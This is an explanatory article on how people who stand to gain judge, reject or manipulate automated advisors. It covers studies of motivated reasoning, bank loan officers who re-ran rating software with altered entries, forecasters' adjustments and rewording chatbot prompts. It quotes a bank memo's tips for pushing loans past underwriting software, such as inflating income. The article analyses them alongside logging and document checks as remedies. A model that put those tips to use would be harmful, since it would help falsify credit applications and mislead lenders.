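# How decision makers who stand to gain judge an automated advisor's recommended plan

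## Stakes, advice and how the effect is measured

An automated advisor is any system, from a scoring formula to a chatbot, that recommends an action which a person may accept, change or reject. Companies have used such systems for years. Johnson & Johnson and JetBlue, for example, invested in algorithms that help to pick promising job applicants and predict which employees will leave (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019, *Algorithm appreciation*). The person who receives the recommendation often stands to gain more from one answer than from another, and psychologists and economists have studied how this affects judgement. Much of their strongest evidence comes from experiments in which people judged risks, arguments or human advice rather than automated advice.

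A regional manager at a retail chain might earn a bonus that grows with the number of shops she opens. The company's planning system forecasts demand and recommends opening six shops next year. She can approve the plan, cut it back or reject it. Approval may well be the right decision, but she gets the bonus even if the shops lose money, so her approval alone is poor evidence that the plan is good.

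She has a stake in the outcome, meaning that she gains or loses depending on which option she chooses, whether or not the choice is correct. If the company had instead promised her a bonus for forecasting next year's sales to within five per cent, she would have a stake in accuracy, meaning that she gains or loses depending on whether her judgement is right. The forecasting bonus gives her no reason to hope for a high number over a low one. Real pay usually combines both kinds of stake. Company shares, for example, may reward her for expanding while investors like growth, but cost her money later if the shops fail.

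### What a wish does to reasoning

The standard account of how these stakes affect thinking comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which reviewed experiments on people reasoning without machines and sorted their motives into accuracy goals and directional goals.

An accuracy goal is the wish to reach the right conclusion, whatever it turns out to be. Experimenters create one by making a wrong judgement more consequential without making any particular conclusion more attractive. This gives people a stake in accuracy. People with that goal put in more effort, relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and were less influenced by a starting number when estimating probabilities. When Philip Tetlock told participants that they would have to justify their views to others, the warning reduced bias only if it came before they saw the evidence.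 Caring about accuracy does not help people who lack a better method. Several biases persisted despite it, and irrelevant details made predictions less extreme, especially among participants who expected to justify them.

A directional goal is the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Most researchers now use "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning in which such a wish affects which evidence a person seeks, believes or remembers. Kunda argues that people try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They search memory for facts and rules that support it but don't notice that the search is one-sided, so they keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from Pyszczynski and Greenberg, calls an "illusion of objectivity". If they cannot find enough evidence, they give up the conclusion, so a wish can change a belief only as far as they can justify the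 change.

That limit makes an automated advisor an interesting case. A manager who wants to expand but has only a hunch must find reasons before she can defend the idea, even to herself. If the planning system recommends expanding, she already has a defence, complete with a number and from a source that apparently has no stake in the decision. If the system recommends staying put, the same limit should restrain her. These predictions extrapolate from Kunda's theory, and only experiments with machines can confirm them.

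The theory has broadly held up, but some parts have stronger support than others. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, consider the evidence clearest for biased evaluation, in which people rate evidence more favourably when they like the conclusion it supports. Biased memory, the mechanism Kunda stressed, has weaker support, since a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found only a small effect that varied a lot between studies. Researchers also disagree about whether a financial stake is enough to bias reasoning. Some hold that a wish distorts reasoning only to the extent that it touches a person's identity, but experiments with abstract learning tasks irrelevant to anyone's identity produced similar distortions. A manager who has built a career on growth probably has both financial and identity-related motives.

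### Weight of advice and the acceptance gap

To measure how far advice moves someone, experimenters ask for an estimate, show the advice and then ask for a second estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person covers:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it outright.

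Suppose the manager first expects a new shop to sell 100 units a week. The system's forecast is 140, and she revises her estimate to 130. Her weight of advice is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. For a second shop she again expects 100, but the forecast is 60, and she lowers her estimate only to 90. Her weight is −10 ÷ −40, or 0.25. The acceptance gap is the difference between how readily a person accepts favourable and unfavourable advice of equal quality, and hers is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.

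Each revision looks reasonable on its own because it moves towards the advice, so the damage appears only across many decisions. If forecasts of 140 and 60 came equally often, the manager's final estimates would average 110, while those of a person who gave both forecasts the same weight, whether large or small, would average 100. For yes-or-no decisions, the gap is the difference between the rates at which a manager follows favourable and unfavourable recommendations. A manager who follows 80 of 100 favourable recommendations and 50 of 100 unfavourable ones has a gap of 30 percentage points.

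The weight a person gives to advice means little unless we know how good the advice is. Logg and colleagues explain that when advice comes from one randomly chosen person, the most accurate policy is generally to average it with one's own estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards the advice. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm averaged the estimates of 314 people, so participants should have dropped their own guesses entirely, but they gave the advice a weight of only 0.34. The acceptance gap therefore has to compare favourable and unfavourable advice of equal quality. Otherwise, a careful person who trusts the better forecast more will look biased.

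The formula is also undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice, because there is no distance to cover. In *Sincere or motivated?*, a study of how American Democrats and Republicans take advice from one another, Zhang and Rand (2023) left out about 14 per cent of participants' ratings for this reason. They also point out that on a coarse scale, a person who has barely changed her mind can score a full weight of 1 by shifting a single point, so they divided the movement by the initial distance plus one.

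Trimming creates another problem when advice is unwelcome. Following common practice, Logg and colleagues reset weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. A manager who responds to a gloomy forecast of 60 by raising her estimate from 100 to 105 has a weight of −0.125. Trimming changes it to 0, the same weight as if she had ignored the forecast, so the measured gap is too small.

### Why a gap does not prove bias

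The bonus may have distorted the manager's judgement, but her gap of 0.5 has at least three other possible explanations.

A decision maker who stands to gain from expansion may have private information. If a competitor's landlord has told her that the competitor is about to close, low forecasts for the competitor's town deserve less weight and high ones more. She may also be sincere but mistaken. Someone who made her career in expansion probably thought well of it before anyone offered her a bonus for it. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss this as the "observational equivalence problem". People usually already believe what they want to be true, so a wish and an honest prior belief predict the same behaviour. Critics raised this objection forcefully against the whole field in the 1970s. It applies equally to studies of selective adherence (following a machine's advice when it fits what one already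 believes or wants, and setting it aside when it does not) and to studies of how a stake shifts people's ratings of risk.

An empty shelf may cost her shops more than unsold stock does. If she therefore adds 10 to every figure, she writes down 100 when she believes 90. A forecast of 140 moves her belief halfway to the forecast, from 90 to 115, and she writes 125, which gives a weight of 0.625. A forecast of 60 also moves her belief halfway, from 90 to 75, and she writes 85, which gives a weight of 0.375. The weights differ by 0.25, half the gap in the original example, even though she treated the two forecasts identically.

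Or she may knowingly overstate her forecast. She thinks the shop will sell 80 but writes 130 and takes the bonus. Her report is self-serving even though her belief is sound. This difference matters to anyone trying to stop the behaviour, because better evidence will not change the conduct of someone who already believes it, but a penalty might.

### Telling the explanations apart

The most powerful test is to assign the stake at random. Kunda called for a similar test, arguing that to detect a directional goal, researchers must compare people with opposite goals who receive the same message, or people with the same goal who receive opposite messages. A company could assign managers by lottery to receive either an expansion bonus or the same money as flat pay, then show both groups the same forecasts. The two groups would be about equal in local knowledge, old enthusiasms and the cost of empty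 shelves. If the gap were larger among the managers with the bonus, the bonus would have caused the difference.

A lottery cannot show whether the bonus changed what the managers believed or only what they wrote down. To find out, experimenters pay for accurate beliefs and ask about them separately from the choice. The manager predicts what the shop will sell, with a reward for being right, and separately says whether she approves the plan. The explanations then predict different pairs of answers, roughly as follows.

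| Explanation of the gap | When a lottery decides who gets the bonus | When belief and choice are separate questions, with pay for an accurate belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private information or honest prior belief | Same gap in both groups | Belief agrees with the choice |
| Unequal costs of error | Same gap in both groups | The padding disappears from the stated belief |
| Knowing self-interest | Larger gap with the bonus | Both groups state the same belief but choose differently |
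| Motivated reasoning | Larger gap with the bonus | The groups state different beliefs |

Zhang and Rand ran a version of these tests that replaced the machine with human advice and the bonus with party loyalty. They recruited 3,206 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, who rated the accuracy of ten non-political headlines on a seven-point scale. Each participant then saw another person's rating, labeled with that person's party, and rated the headline again. The advice was always the average verdict of professional fact-checkers, so following it was the best way to earn money. A random half could earn up to $10 for the second rating and the other half one cent.

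Democrats moved less towards the advice when it came from a Republican, while Republicans showed no such difference. The $10 did not shrink the Democrats' gap. Zhang and Rand had expected it to, on the theory that people avoid siding with political opponents because it is unpleasant and would stop if paid enough. In a separate question, Democrats said that members of their own party were better at the task, although the two groups had performed almost equally. A $10 reward for accuracy did not change that answer. When participants then saw results favouring the other party, they shifted their beliefs towards it by about 19 percentage points. These findings suggest that the gap reflects a sincere error about who is competent rather than a reluctance to side with opponents.

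The study gives reason for caution about inferring motives from a gap, but its evidence is limited. Its central result is a failure to find an effect, $10 may have been too little, and nobody stood to profit from a particular answer. Paying for accuracy can expose pretence, but it does much less against self-deception that is already complete, because people who have convinced themselves of a belief will report it whatever the reward. Zhang and Rand themselves say that their results do not show how the Democrats' mistaken belief arose. Tetlock's finding about timing suggests offering payment before people see the evidence, when the offer can still change how they interpret it. Hutmacher and colleagues report that incentives for accuracy do reduce motivated reasoning "at least to a certain degree".

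Another approach is to measure the wish and the prior belief directly. In an experiment by Celniker and Ditto, which Hutmacher and colleagues describe, participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, with only some of them knowing its results. Wishes and prior beliefs each contributed to the bias. Separating the two statistically is weaker than random assignment, since people may believe something because they want it or want it because they believe it. A bonus has the advantage that experimenters can assign it at random, unlike party loyalty.

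### Attitudes to machines when nothing is at stake

People also hold general attitudes to machine advice that are unrelated to profit. Automation bias is following a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs better. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when the same advice comes from a person. Any of these can raise or lower the weight people give to a machine's advice, whether welcome or unwelcome, so giving little weight to an unwelcome forecast is not in itself a sign of self-interest.

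The term algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw its errors. All then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's, at $1 for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the truth. Their only stake was therefore in accuracy, and the model was the better forecaster. Across the studies, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human.

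Logg and colleagues found the reverse among people who had seen no errors. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. They weighted this advice at 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. Predictions of song rankings and romantic attraction gave similar results. These findings are compatible with the earlier studies, in which participants who had not yet seen the model err either preferred it or were indifferent. Expertise also mattered, as 70 American national security professionals discounted advice from every source, which made their forecasts less accurate.

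Later reviews suggest that much of this depends on the task. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pooled more than 160 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and found that people preferred AI where they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives forecasts of product sales as an example. Among consumers, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a slight average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation across 76,142 participants, that varied strongly with context. A manager reading a sales forecast is therefore probably inclined to trust it even without a bonus at stake, so an experiment on the bonus's effect needs a comparison group without one.

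Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, also found that people are more willing to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Their participants had no reason to prefer high forecasts to low ones, unlike a manager who earns a bonus for expansion.

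## Changing the inputs and running the system again

The retail manager took each forecast as it came and decided how far to believe it, but she could also have changed the inputs. When the planning system recommends against a new shop, she can raise her estimate of the number of passers-by and run the forecast again to see whether the result improves. She then never needs an override, which is a person's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. An auditor would find no acceptance gap in her files, because they no longer contain the unfavourable recommendations, only the favourable ones she followed.

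### A bank whose software decided

The best evidence that people change the inputs and run the system again comes from consumer lending. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, examined 242,011 loan applications that 5,634 officers of a major European bank handled between May 2008 and June 2010. An officer entered the applicant's income, living costs, assets and debts. The bank's software combined these with a credit bureau's score, the applicant's record with the bank and personal details such as age, and produced a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It rejected every application rated worse than a cut-off. The officer could not overrule the rejection, but could change the entries and ask for a new rating.

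On top of a fixed salary, the bank paid officers a bonus of up to 25 per cent, which depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether the borrowers repaid. The officers therefore had a stake in the outcome but almost none in accuracy. They gained most by getting a loan past the cut-off, since the fee for doing so was on average about twenty times the extra fee for improving the loan's rating by one notch. The bank also ranked its officers against each other every week.

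The officers ran the software 442,255 times, an average of 1.83 times per application. They ran at least half of the applications only once, but ran one 69 times. The bank's official systems kept only the last run for each application. A single risk-management system stored every run, but officers generally did not know this, and the bank's own risk managers had rarely used the system.

On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the European economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11. It didn't change the officers' targets or anything else in the rating or bonus system. An applicant rated 12 would therefore have passed in December and failed in January. Officers gave such applicants an average of 1.93 runs before the change and 2.76 afterwards. For applicants rated 15, who had narrowly failed under the old cut-off and now failed by more, the average fell from 3.23 runs to 2.73. For ratings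 of 1 to 10, which passed under both rules, the averages barely changed. With customer, loan and officer characteristics held constant, failing the first run was associated with roughly 30 per cent more runs. About 16 per cent of the applications that failed at first had passed by the last run.

### Correction or manipulation

Officers make typing errors, and customers remember an old debt or a second salary halfway through an interview, so an officer can have an honest reason to run the software again. The moving cut-off does not show whether the changes were honest, because an officer might check her entries only when the software rejects a customer and then correct them accurately.

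Berg and colleagues trace one loan of 4,000 euros through an afternoon in May 2009, when the cut-off was 11.

| Time | Monthly income (euros) | Debts (euros) | Rating | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4:03:24 pm | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:14:28 pm | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
| 4:15:00 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 pm | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | Software rejects |
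| 4:16:23 pm | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Officer books the loan |

The first three runs could have been corrections. In the fourth, the officer entered debts of 19,000 euros and the software rejected the loan. Within fifty-two seconds, she had changed the figure back to 10,000 and booked the loan. This is hard to interpret as self-deception, though the economists chose the case because it is so striking.

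To find out whether such cases were common, they looked at loan defaults. If extra runs only correct mistakes, the final rating should predict risk as well for loans with extra runs as for any others, and knowing the number of runs should not improve the prediction. This should hold even if an officer checks only her rejected applications, provided her corrections are true.

Loans that only just passed the bank's cut-off defaulted more often when the loan officer had run the rating system more than twice. After the bank tightened the cut-off from rating 14 to rating 11, 10.1 per cent of loans at rating 11 defaulted within a year if the officer had used more than two runs, compared with 7.8 per cent if she had used one or two. Under the old cut-off, the figures at rating 14 were 12.1 and 7.1 per cent. The difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level at any other rating. Across all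 loans, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of runs (about 1.6) was associated with 10 to 15 per cent more defaults, relative to a base default rate of 2.5 per cent.

Loans also defaulted more often when the officer spent less time on each run. Defaults were more common when the officer had lowered the figures for debts and living costs, but showed no clear link with increases in income or assets. An officer needs a document to add income but can leave out a debt without one.

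The extra runs were not assigned at random, so other explanations are possible. People with tangled finances might need more corrections and also be riskier than their rating suggests, but that would raise defaults at every rating, and the excess appears only at the last one that passes. An applicant whom an honest correction lifts just over the line may also be riskier than the average applicant with the same rating. This is harder to dismiss, but it probably explains little under the old cut-off. Among loans with one or two runs, ratings 13 and 14 had similar default rates (7.8 and 7.1 per cent), so being near the edge of a rating should not have mattered much. The study shows that officers responded to where the reward lay. Because it had no group of officers on flat pay, it does not show how much they would have tinkered with the inputs for other reasons, such as a wish to help the customer.

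Berg, Puri and Rocholl reach the same conclusion in the peer-reviewed version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), which uses "almost a quarter million" applications. They also report that low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year, and that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity (its profit as a share of shareholders' capital) by 1.5 percentage points. The detailed counts of runs and the default rates come from the 2013 working paper.

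Officers can also learn the method from colleagues. In 2008 the *Oregonian* newspaper obtained a memo called "Zippy Cheats & Tricks", which a representative of the American bank Chase had e-mailed to mortgage brokers. Zippy was Chase's automated underwriting system, and the memo explained how to get approval for loans that it would otherwise reject, according to HousingWire's *It’s always the weakest link*. Boing Boing's *Chase caught with hand in the cookie jar* (2008) lists the memo's three steps, which were to enter all of an applicant's pay as base income, leave out gifts towards the down payment and, if those steps failed, inflate the income: "Inch it up $500 to see if you can get the findings you want." Nobody knows how many brokers followed the memo. Chase fired the representative, who said that she had not written it. *How to Get an “Iffy” loan approved at JPM Chase* (2008) notes,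 with some sarcasm, that a spokesperson denied it was official policy.

### The arithmetic of repeated runs

The loan officers had to change an entry to get a new rating. Many newer systems give different answers to the same question, so a user can get the answer they want just by asking repeatedly.

Suppose a bad plan has a one-in-five chance of passing any single run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it passes at least once is 67 per cent in five runs (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89 per cent in ten. If the user can run the system five times and show the best result, the share of bad plans that the check stops falls from four in five to about one in three.

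Running a forecast several times and reporting the highest result gives an estimate that is too high on average. Suppose a new shop will really sell 100 units a week, and forecasts of its sales have independent errors that follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 20. A manager who runs five forecasts and reports the highest will report 123 on average, which is 1.16 standard deviations too high. If she reported the mean of all five, she would be right on average, and the standard deviation of her error would be about 9, compared with 20 for a single forecast. Running the system five times can therefore improve accuracy, and the harm comes entirely from picking the highest result.

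Runs of one system usually share some of their error. If the planning system overrates city-centre shops, it overrates them in every run. Only the part of the error that differs between runs affects which run is highest, so the average excess from picking the highest shrinks to 1.16 × √(1 − ρ) standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two runs. The table shows the effect for five runs, assuming bell-shaped errors throughout.

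| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Chance that a bad plan passes at least once | Average excess of the highest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67% | 1.16 standard deviations |
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 31% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

When runs are correlated, a user gains less by trying again, but the error the runs share remains. At a correlation of 1, one bad plan in five still passes, and five matching answers are no better evidence than one. The bank's formula was such a system, since identical entries gave identical ratings. An officer who wanted a different rating and had no mistake to correct had to enter something false.

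### Rewording, regenerating and changing models

Rewording a question truthfully can often change a chatbot's answer, apart from any tendency it has to agree with the user. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes and put them to seven language models at several levels of risk. One version of a question might give a 60 per cent chance of success, and another a 40 per cent chance of not succeeding. The odds are identical, but the advice (yes, no or uncertain) differed between the two versions in 32.4 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6 per cent for Qwen3-VL to 63.3 per cent for the older GPT-4o-mini.

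Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63 per cent. In 1,982 of the 2,153 changes, a "no" under the failure wording became "uncertain" under the success wording, or an "uncertain" became a "yes". A user who wants to go ahead can therefore guess which wording to try. Even "uncertain" may be enough for her, since it leaves the decision to her.

Asking the same question again achieves much less than changing its wording. In a smaller test with three of the models, repeating a question in the same words changed the advice in 7.1 per cent of comparisons, while switching between success and failure wordings changed it in 34.3 per cent. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that five models answered between 89.6 and 97.4 per cent of 270 factual security questions consistently over ten runs, though one run of Gemini 3.1 recommended stricter file permissions for private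 data than another. Recommended sums of money can also vary. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) describes a test that repeated identical queries five times, and most of the variation in the figures arose when the model wrote its advice afresh.

Getting the same answer on repeated runs can be misleading. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that, in a task that involved prioritising genes from experimental data, a prompt could produce nearly the same list on every run, while a slightly reworded prompt could produce a markedly different one. Errors are closely correlated across runs of the same prompt, and less so when the prompt is reworded. A manager who tests a welcome answer by pressing "regenerate" will therefore overestimate how robust it is.

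A decision maker can also change models. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines research in which language models label texts and the researcher then tests a hypothesis on the labels. A researcher free to choose any model and prompt could reach a wrong conclusion in 96.3 per cent of cases and a correct one in 98.9 per cent. With only the top models, the figures were 66.5 and 95.1 per cent. A researcher who stops at the first agreeable result could therefore often reach either a wrong or a correct conclusion. The paper's figures don't measure how often researchers actually choose models or prompts this way.

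Experienced users may be better at such a search. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), frequent ChatGPT users varied their prompts more than occasional users did, although they had no stake in a particular answer. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often people who do have a stake reword a question, regenerate an answer, or consult several models and cite the one that agreed with them. Judging by the bank's officers, some probably would, and an agreeable answer would give them the kind of justification Kunda describes. Experimenters could measure this by assigning a bonus at random, recording every prompt, and comparing how often each group tries again after favorable and unfavorable answers.

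### Logging runs, locking inputs and checking documents

The first remedy is a log of every run, which the bank already kept but hardly used. A reviewer can see all five runs behind the 4,000-euro loan in the log, but only one in the official file. In the published version of their paper, Berg and colleagues conclude that banks must either avoid skewed incentives or have robust procedures for detecting false entries.

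The number of runs alone is a poor sign of manipulation, however. Applicants with the best rating averaged about 1.45 runs, even though nobody had a reason to inflate their ratings. At rating 11, nine in ten loans with three or more runs did not default in their first year. The sequence of entries is more informative, for instance when a rejection is followed by a quick cut in the entered debts and then an approval. Even this check may miss skilled officers, since the working paper suggests that experienced ones need fewer tries to reach the rating they want. Officers who know about the log can also work out the numbers on paper before the first run. With chatbots, a log can miss even more, because an employee who dislikes the answer from her company's system can ask another one on her phone.

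Locking an input means taking it from a source that the user cannot edit. At the bank, the part of the rating that officers could influence through their entries improved between the first and last runs, especially for applicants who had failed. The credit bureau and account history scores hardly changed. Officers also used about 4 per cent fewer runs for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account history. But a complete lock would preserve typing errors, so a bank needs a way to reopen an entry, with a stated reason and a document attached.

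The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a fixed form of question. When Zhang and colleagues stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure in every prompt, the share of cases in which the two wordings led to different advice fell from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, about the rate for repeating an identical prompt. Instructing the model to look past the wording reduced the share only to 22.8 per cent. The researchers point out that consistent advice can still be bad.

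A template also cannot keep an input constant if it is a matter of opinion, such as an investor's tolerance for risk. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a language model's advice responds to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers' advice does. People's answers to questions about risk tolerance change when they answer again, so one person can receive very different recommendations on two days. A salesperson on commission could ask a client the questions again in the hope of getting a recommendation that pays more.

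Documents are the third safeguard. The bank archived papers such as salary certificates and later examined a random sample of files, but did not check each loan before granting it. The more files an officer falsifies, the more likely a random sample is to include one. If she falsifies twenty and the bank opens 5 per cent of files at random, it has a 64 per cent chance of opening at least one of hers. But if she has left out a debt, the documents in the file may contain nothing false, and the checker has to ask other lenders or a credit register. The Chase memo dealt with stated-income loans, for which the lender relied on the income that the borrower claimed.

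Checking also changes what people submit. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that review by a second person led loan officers in small-business lending to propose inflated ratings, which the human reviewers anticipated and partly reversed. Cohn, Rajan and Strobl (2016), in *Credit Ratings*, derive a related result in a mathematical model of rating agencies and the firms they rate, with no automated advisor. Better screening makes a high rating harder to get but also more valuable, so it can increase manipulation when the cost of manipulating is moderate.

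## Accepting welcome advice and resisting unwelcome advice

The bank's officers changed their entries because they could not overrule the software. Many people who use an automated advisor can follow its recommendation, adjust it or set it aside, so someone with a stake in the outcome does not need to change the inputs. She only has to hold an unwelcome recommendation to a stricter standard than a welcome one.

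### How checking becomes one-sided

Suppose the retail manager opens two reports from the planning system. The first recommends a new shop. She glances at the sales forecast, remembers a successful shop in a similar town and approves the plan. The second recommends against a shop. She asks how old the population figures are, notices that the system has missed a new housing estate and calls a colleague to ask whether the system has been wrong about coastal towns before. She probably would have found a fault in the first report too if she had looked.

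Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, describe people as asking "Can I believe this?" about a conclusion they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike. People can usually accept the conclusion they like, because almost any claim has some evidence in its favour, and reject the one they dislike, because almost all evidence can be criticised. Kunda argued that people need a justification for what they want to believe. The two questions explain why they so often find one, since people stop looking once they have an answer they can accept.

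This can bias a manager's decisions even if every fault she finds is real. Say the system makes 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable recommendations, and 20 of each are wrong. She checks the favourable ones quickly and catches 5 of the 20 errors, but she checks the unfavourable ones thoroughly and catches 15. She never mistakes a sound recommendation for a bad one. As a result, she opens 15 shops that she should not have opened and fails to open only 5 that she should have. She follows 95 favourable recommendations and 85 unfavourable ones, so her acceptance gap is 10 percentage points. All 20 of her overrides are correct, so an auditor who examined only those would miss the 20 bad decisions she made by accepting wrong recommendations.

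Peter Ditto and David Lopez's *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) reports three experiments on how much evidence people demand. None involved a machine's advice. In the first, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards, one at a time, that held unflattering information about him. According to Decision Science News, participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept turning them over in search of something good.

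In the other two experiments, participants used a strip of paper to test their own saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Those who got the bad result took longer to decide that the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have spoiled it. Retesting resembles what the loan officers did when the software rejected a customer, except that these participants had no customer to please and no fee to earn.

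Dawson and colleagues used a logic puzzle to show that suspicion can improve reasoning. Participants see four cards, marked E, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. In a typical study, about 20 per cent of people get this right. Many turn over the 4, which cannot break the rule, and forget the 7.

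In Dawson and colleagues' version, 44 students filled in a questionnaire that classed them as having strong, changeable emotions or mild, steady ones. They then chose two of four cards to test a claim that everyone in one of these classes had died early. Among students whose own class was said to die early, 46 per cent (11 of 24) chose correctly, compared with 10 per cent (2 of 20) of the others. The groups were small, but a second experiment, in which the claim supported an offensive stereotype about the participants, gave a similar result. A general wish to do well seems to help much less. Dawson and colleagues note that people offered money for the right answer tend to try hard and still fail.

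A manager who picks apart an unwelcome forecast may therefore be reasoning better than usual. If so, the remedy is to examine welcome forecasts just as closely. But a sales forecast gives her much more room to find faults that don't matter than the puzzle does, since the puzzle has a correct answer that a suspicious person can find.

### What planners do to computer forecasts

Demand planning offers large-scale field evidence of overrides. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Three manufactured medicines, food and household cleaning products respectively, and the fourth was a national retailer. At each company, software forecast each product's sales from its past sales. Planners could then raise or lower the forecast, usually at a meeting with colleagues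 from departments such as marketing and production.

At three of the four companies, these adjustments improved accuracy on average. But upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more of them went in the wrong direction. For example, a planner adjusts in the wrong direction if she raises a forecast of 600 units to 650 and the company then sells 580.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working-paper version, gives detailed figures for the manufacturers. The published figures may differ slightly.

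| Manufacturers' adjustments | Upward (4,013) | Downward (3,392) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong direction | 34.4% | 28.3% |
| Right direction, but too far | 32.0% | 25.2% |
| Final forecast higher than actual sales | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| Mean error, before and after adjustment | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Median error, before and after adjustment | 20.2% → 17.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |

An unbiased forecast is too high about half the time. Forecasts that planners lowered came close to that, but those they raised were too high in two cases out of three. The planners used information the software lacked to pick the right products to raise, whose original forecasts were too low by a median of 9.8 per cent. But they raised these forecasts about twice as much as they should have, which left them too high by a median of 9.4 per cent.

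Raising forecasts made the mean error much worse but slightly improved the median, so most of the harm came from a minority of very large misses. Small upward adjustments were the least informed, going in the right direction only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for large ones.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that adjustments at the manufacturers cut the mean error by 3.6 percentage points, and that the cut would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments. This comparison overstates the benefit of a ban, because the 20 points appear to be the average over downward adjustments alone and the 3.6 points the average over both kinds. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts in the working paper, a ban would have cut the error by about 9 points, still more than twice what the planners achieved with full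 discretion.

The forecasts that planners left unchanged give some indication of how easily people accept welcome advice. The manufacturers' planners left 3,174 alone. The median error of these forecasts was close to zero, but on average they were 44 per cent too high, so a few must have been far too high. Assuming that each product would sell as much as in the previous month would have given a mean error of 37.5 per cent, compared with the software's 60.5 per cent. The planners apparently accepted some inflated forecasts that recent sales should have led them to question.

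Part of that average arises because a forecast can be 300 per cent too high but never more than 100 per cent too low. The same is true when the previous month's sales are used as the forecast, yet those were only about 10 per cent too high on average. A better excuse for the planners is that they had only provisional figures for the latest sales when they made their forecasts.

### Optimism, incentives and stock levels

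These findings do not show that planners wanted high forecasts because they would profit from them. The planners' stakes were not randomly assigned, and planners in all four companies told the researchers that they aimed for accuracy. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the pattern to a general human tendency to optimism and to the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. A planner on a flat salary who expects every promotion to work would produce the same pattern.

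She would also have no trouble defending her adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin found that people at the review meetings had a ready explanation for every movement in the sales graphs, including random ones. For example, they said that customers had stocked up before a price rise, and that high interest rates had kept them from doing so the year before. People who can explain any movement can justify an adjustment whether or not they have a bonus to protect.

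A high forecast is not necessarily the welcome one. A salesperson who earns a bonus for beating the forecast wants it to be low. Fildes and colleagues cite an American survey in which 70.4 per cent of respondents preferred to forecast too low, and a British one that found no preference either way. In a third study, of product managers at a multinational company, 92 per cent of forecasters thought that organisational politics influenced their forecasts, but they were not asked in which direction. A good test of whether optimism is the whole explanation would compare planners who gain from high forecasts with planners who gain from low ones. If it is, both groups should err on the high side.

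The retailer's forecasts show how an honest purpose can look like bias. Its planners adjusted in the wrong direction in 50.6 per cent of upward changes and 20.5 per cent of downward ones, a far wider difference than at the manufacturers. But Fildes and Goodwin found that many of these planners were estimating how much stock the shops would need to seldom run out, which is higher than the sales they would expect. Like the retail manager who adds 10 to every figure, they were allowing for the cost of empty shelves. They still called their figures forecasts, so colleagues could easily have mistaken them for sales predictions.

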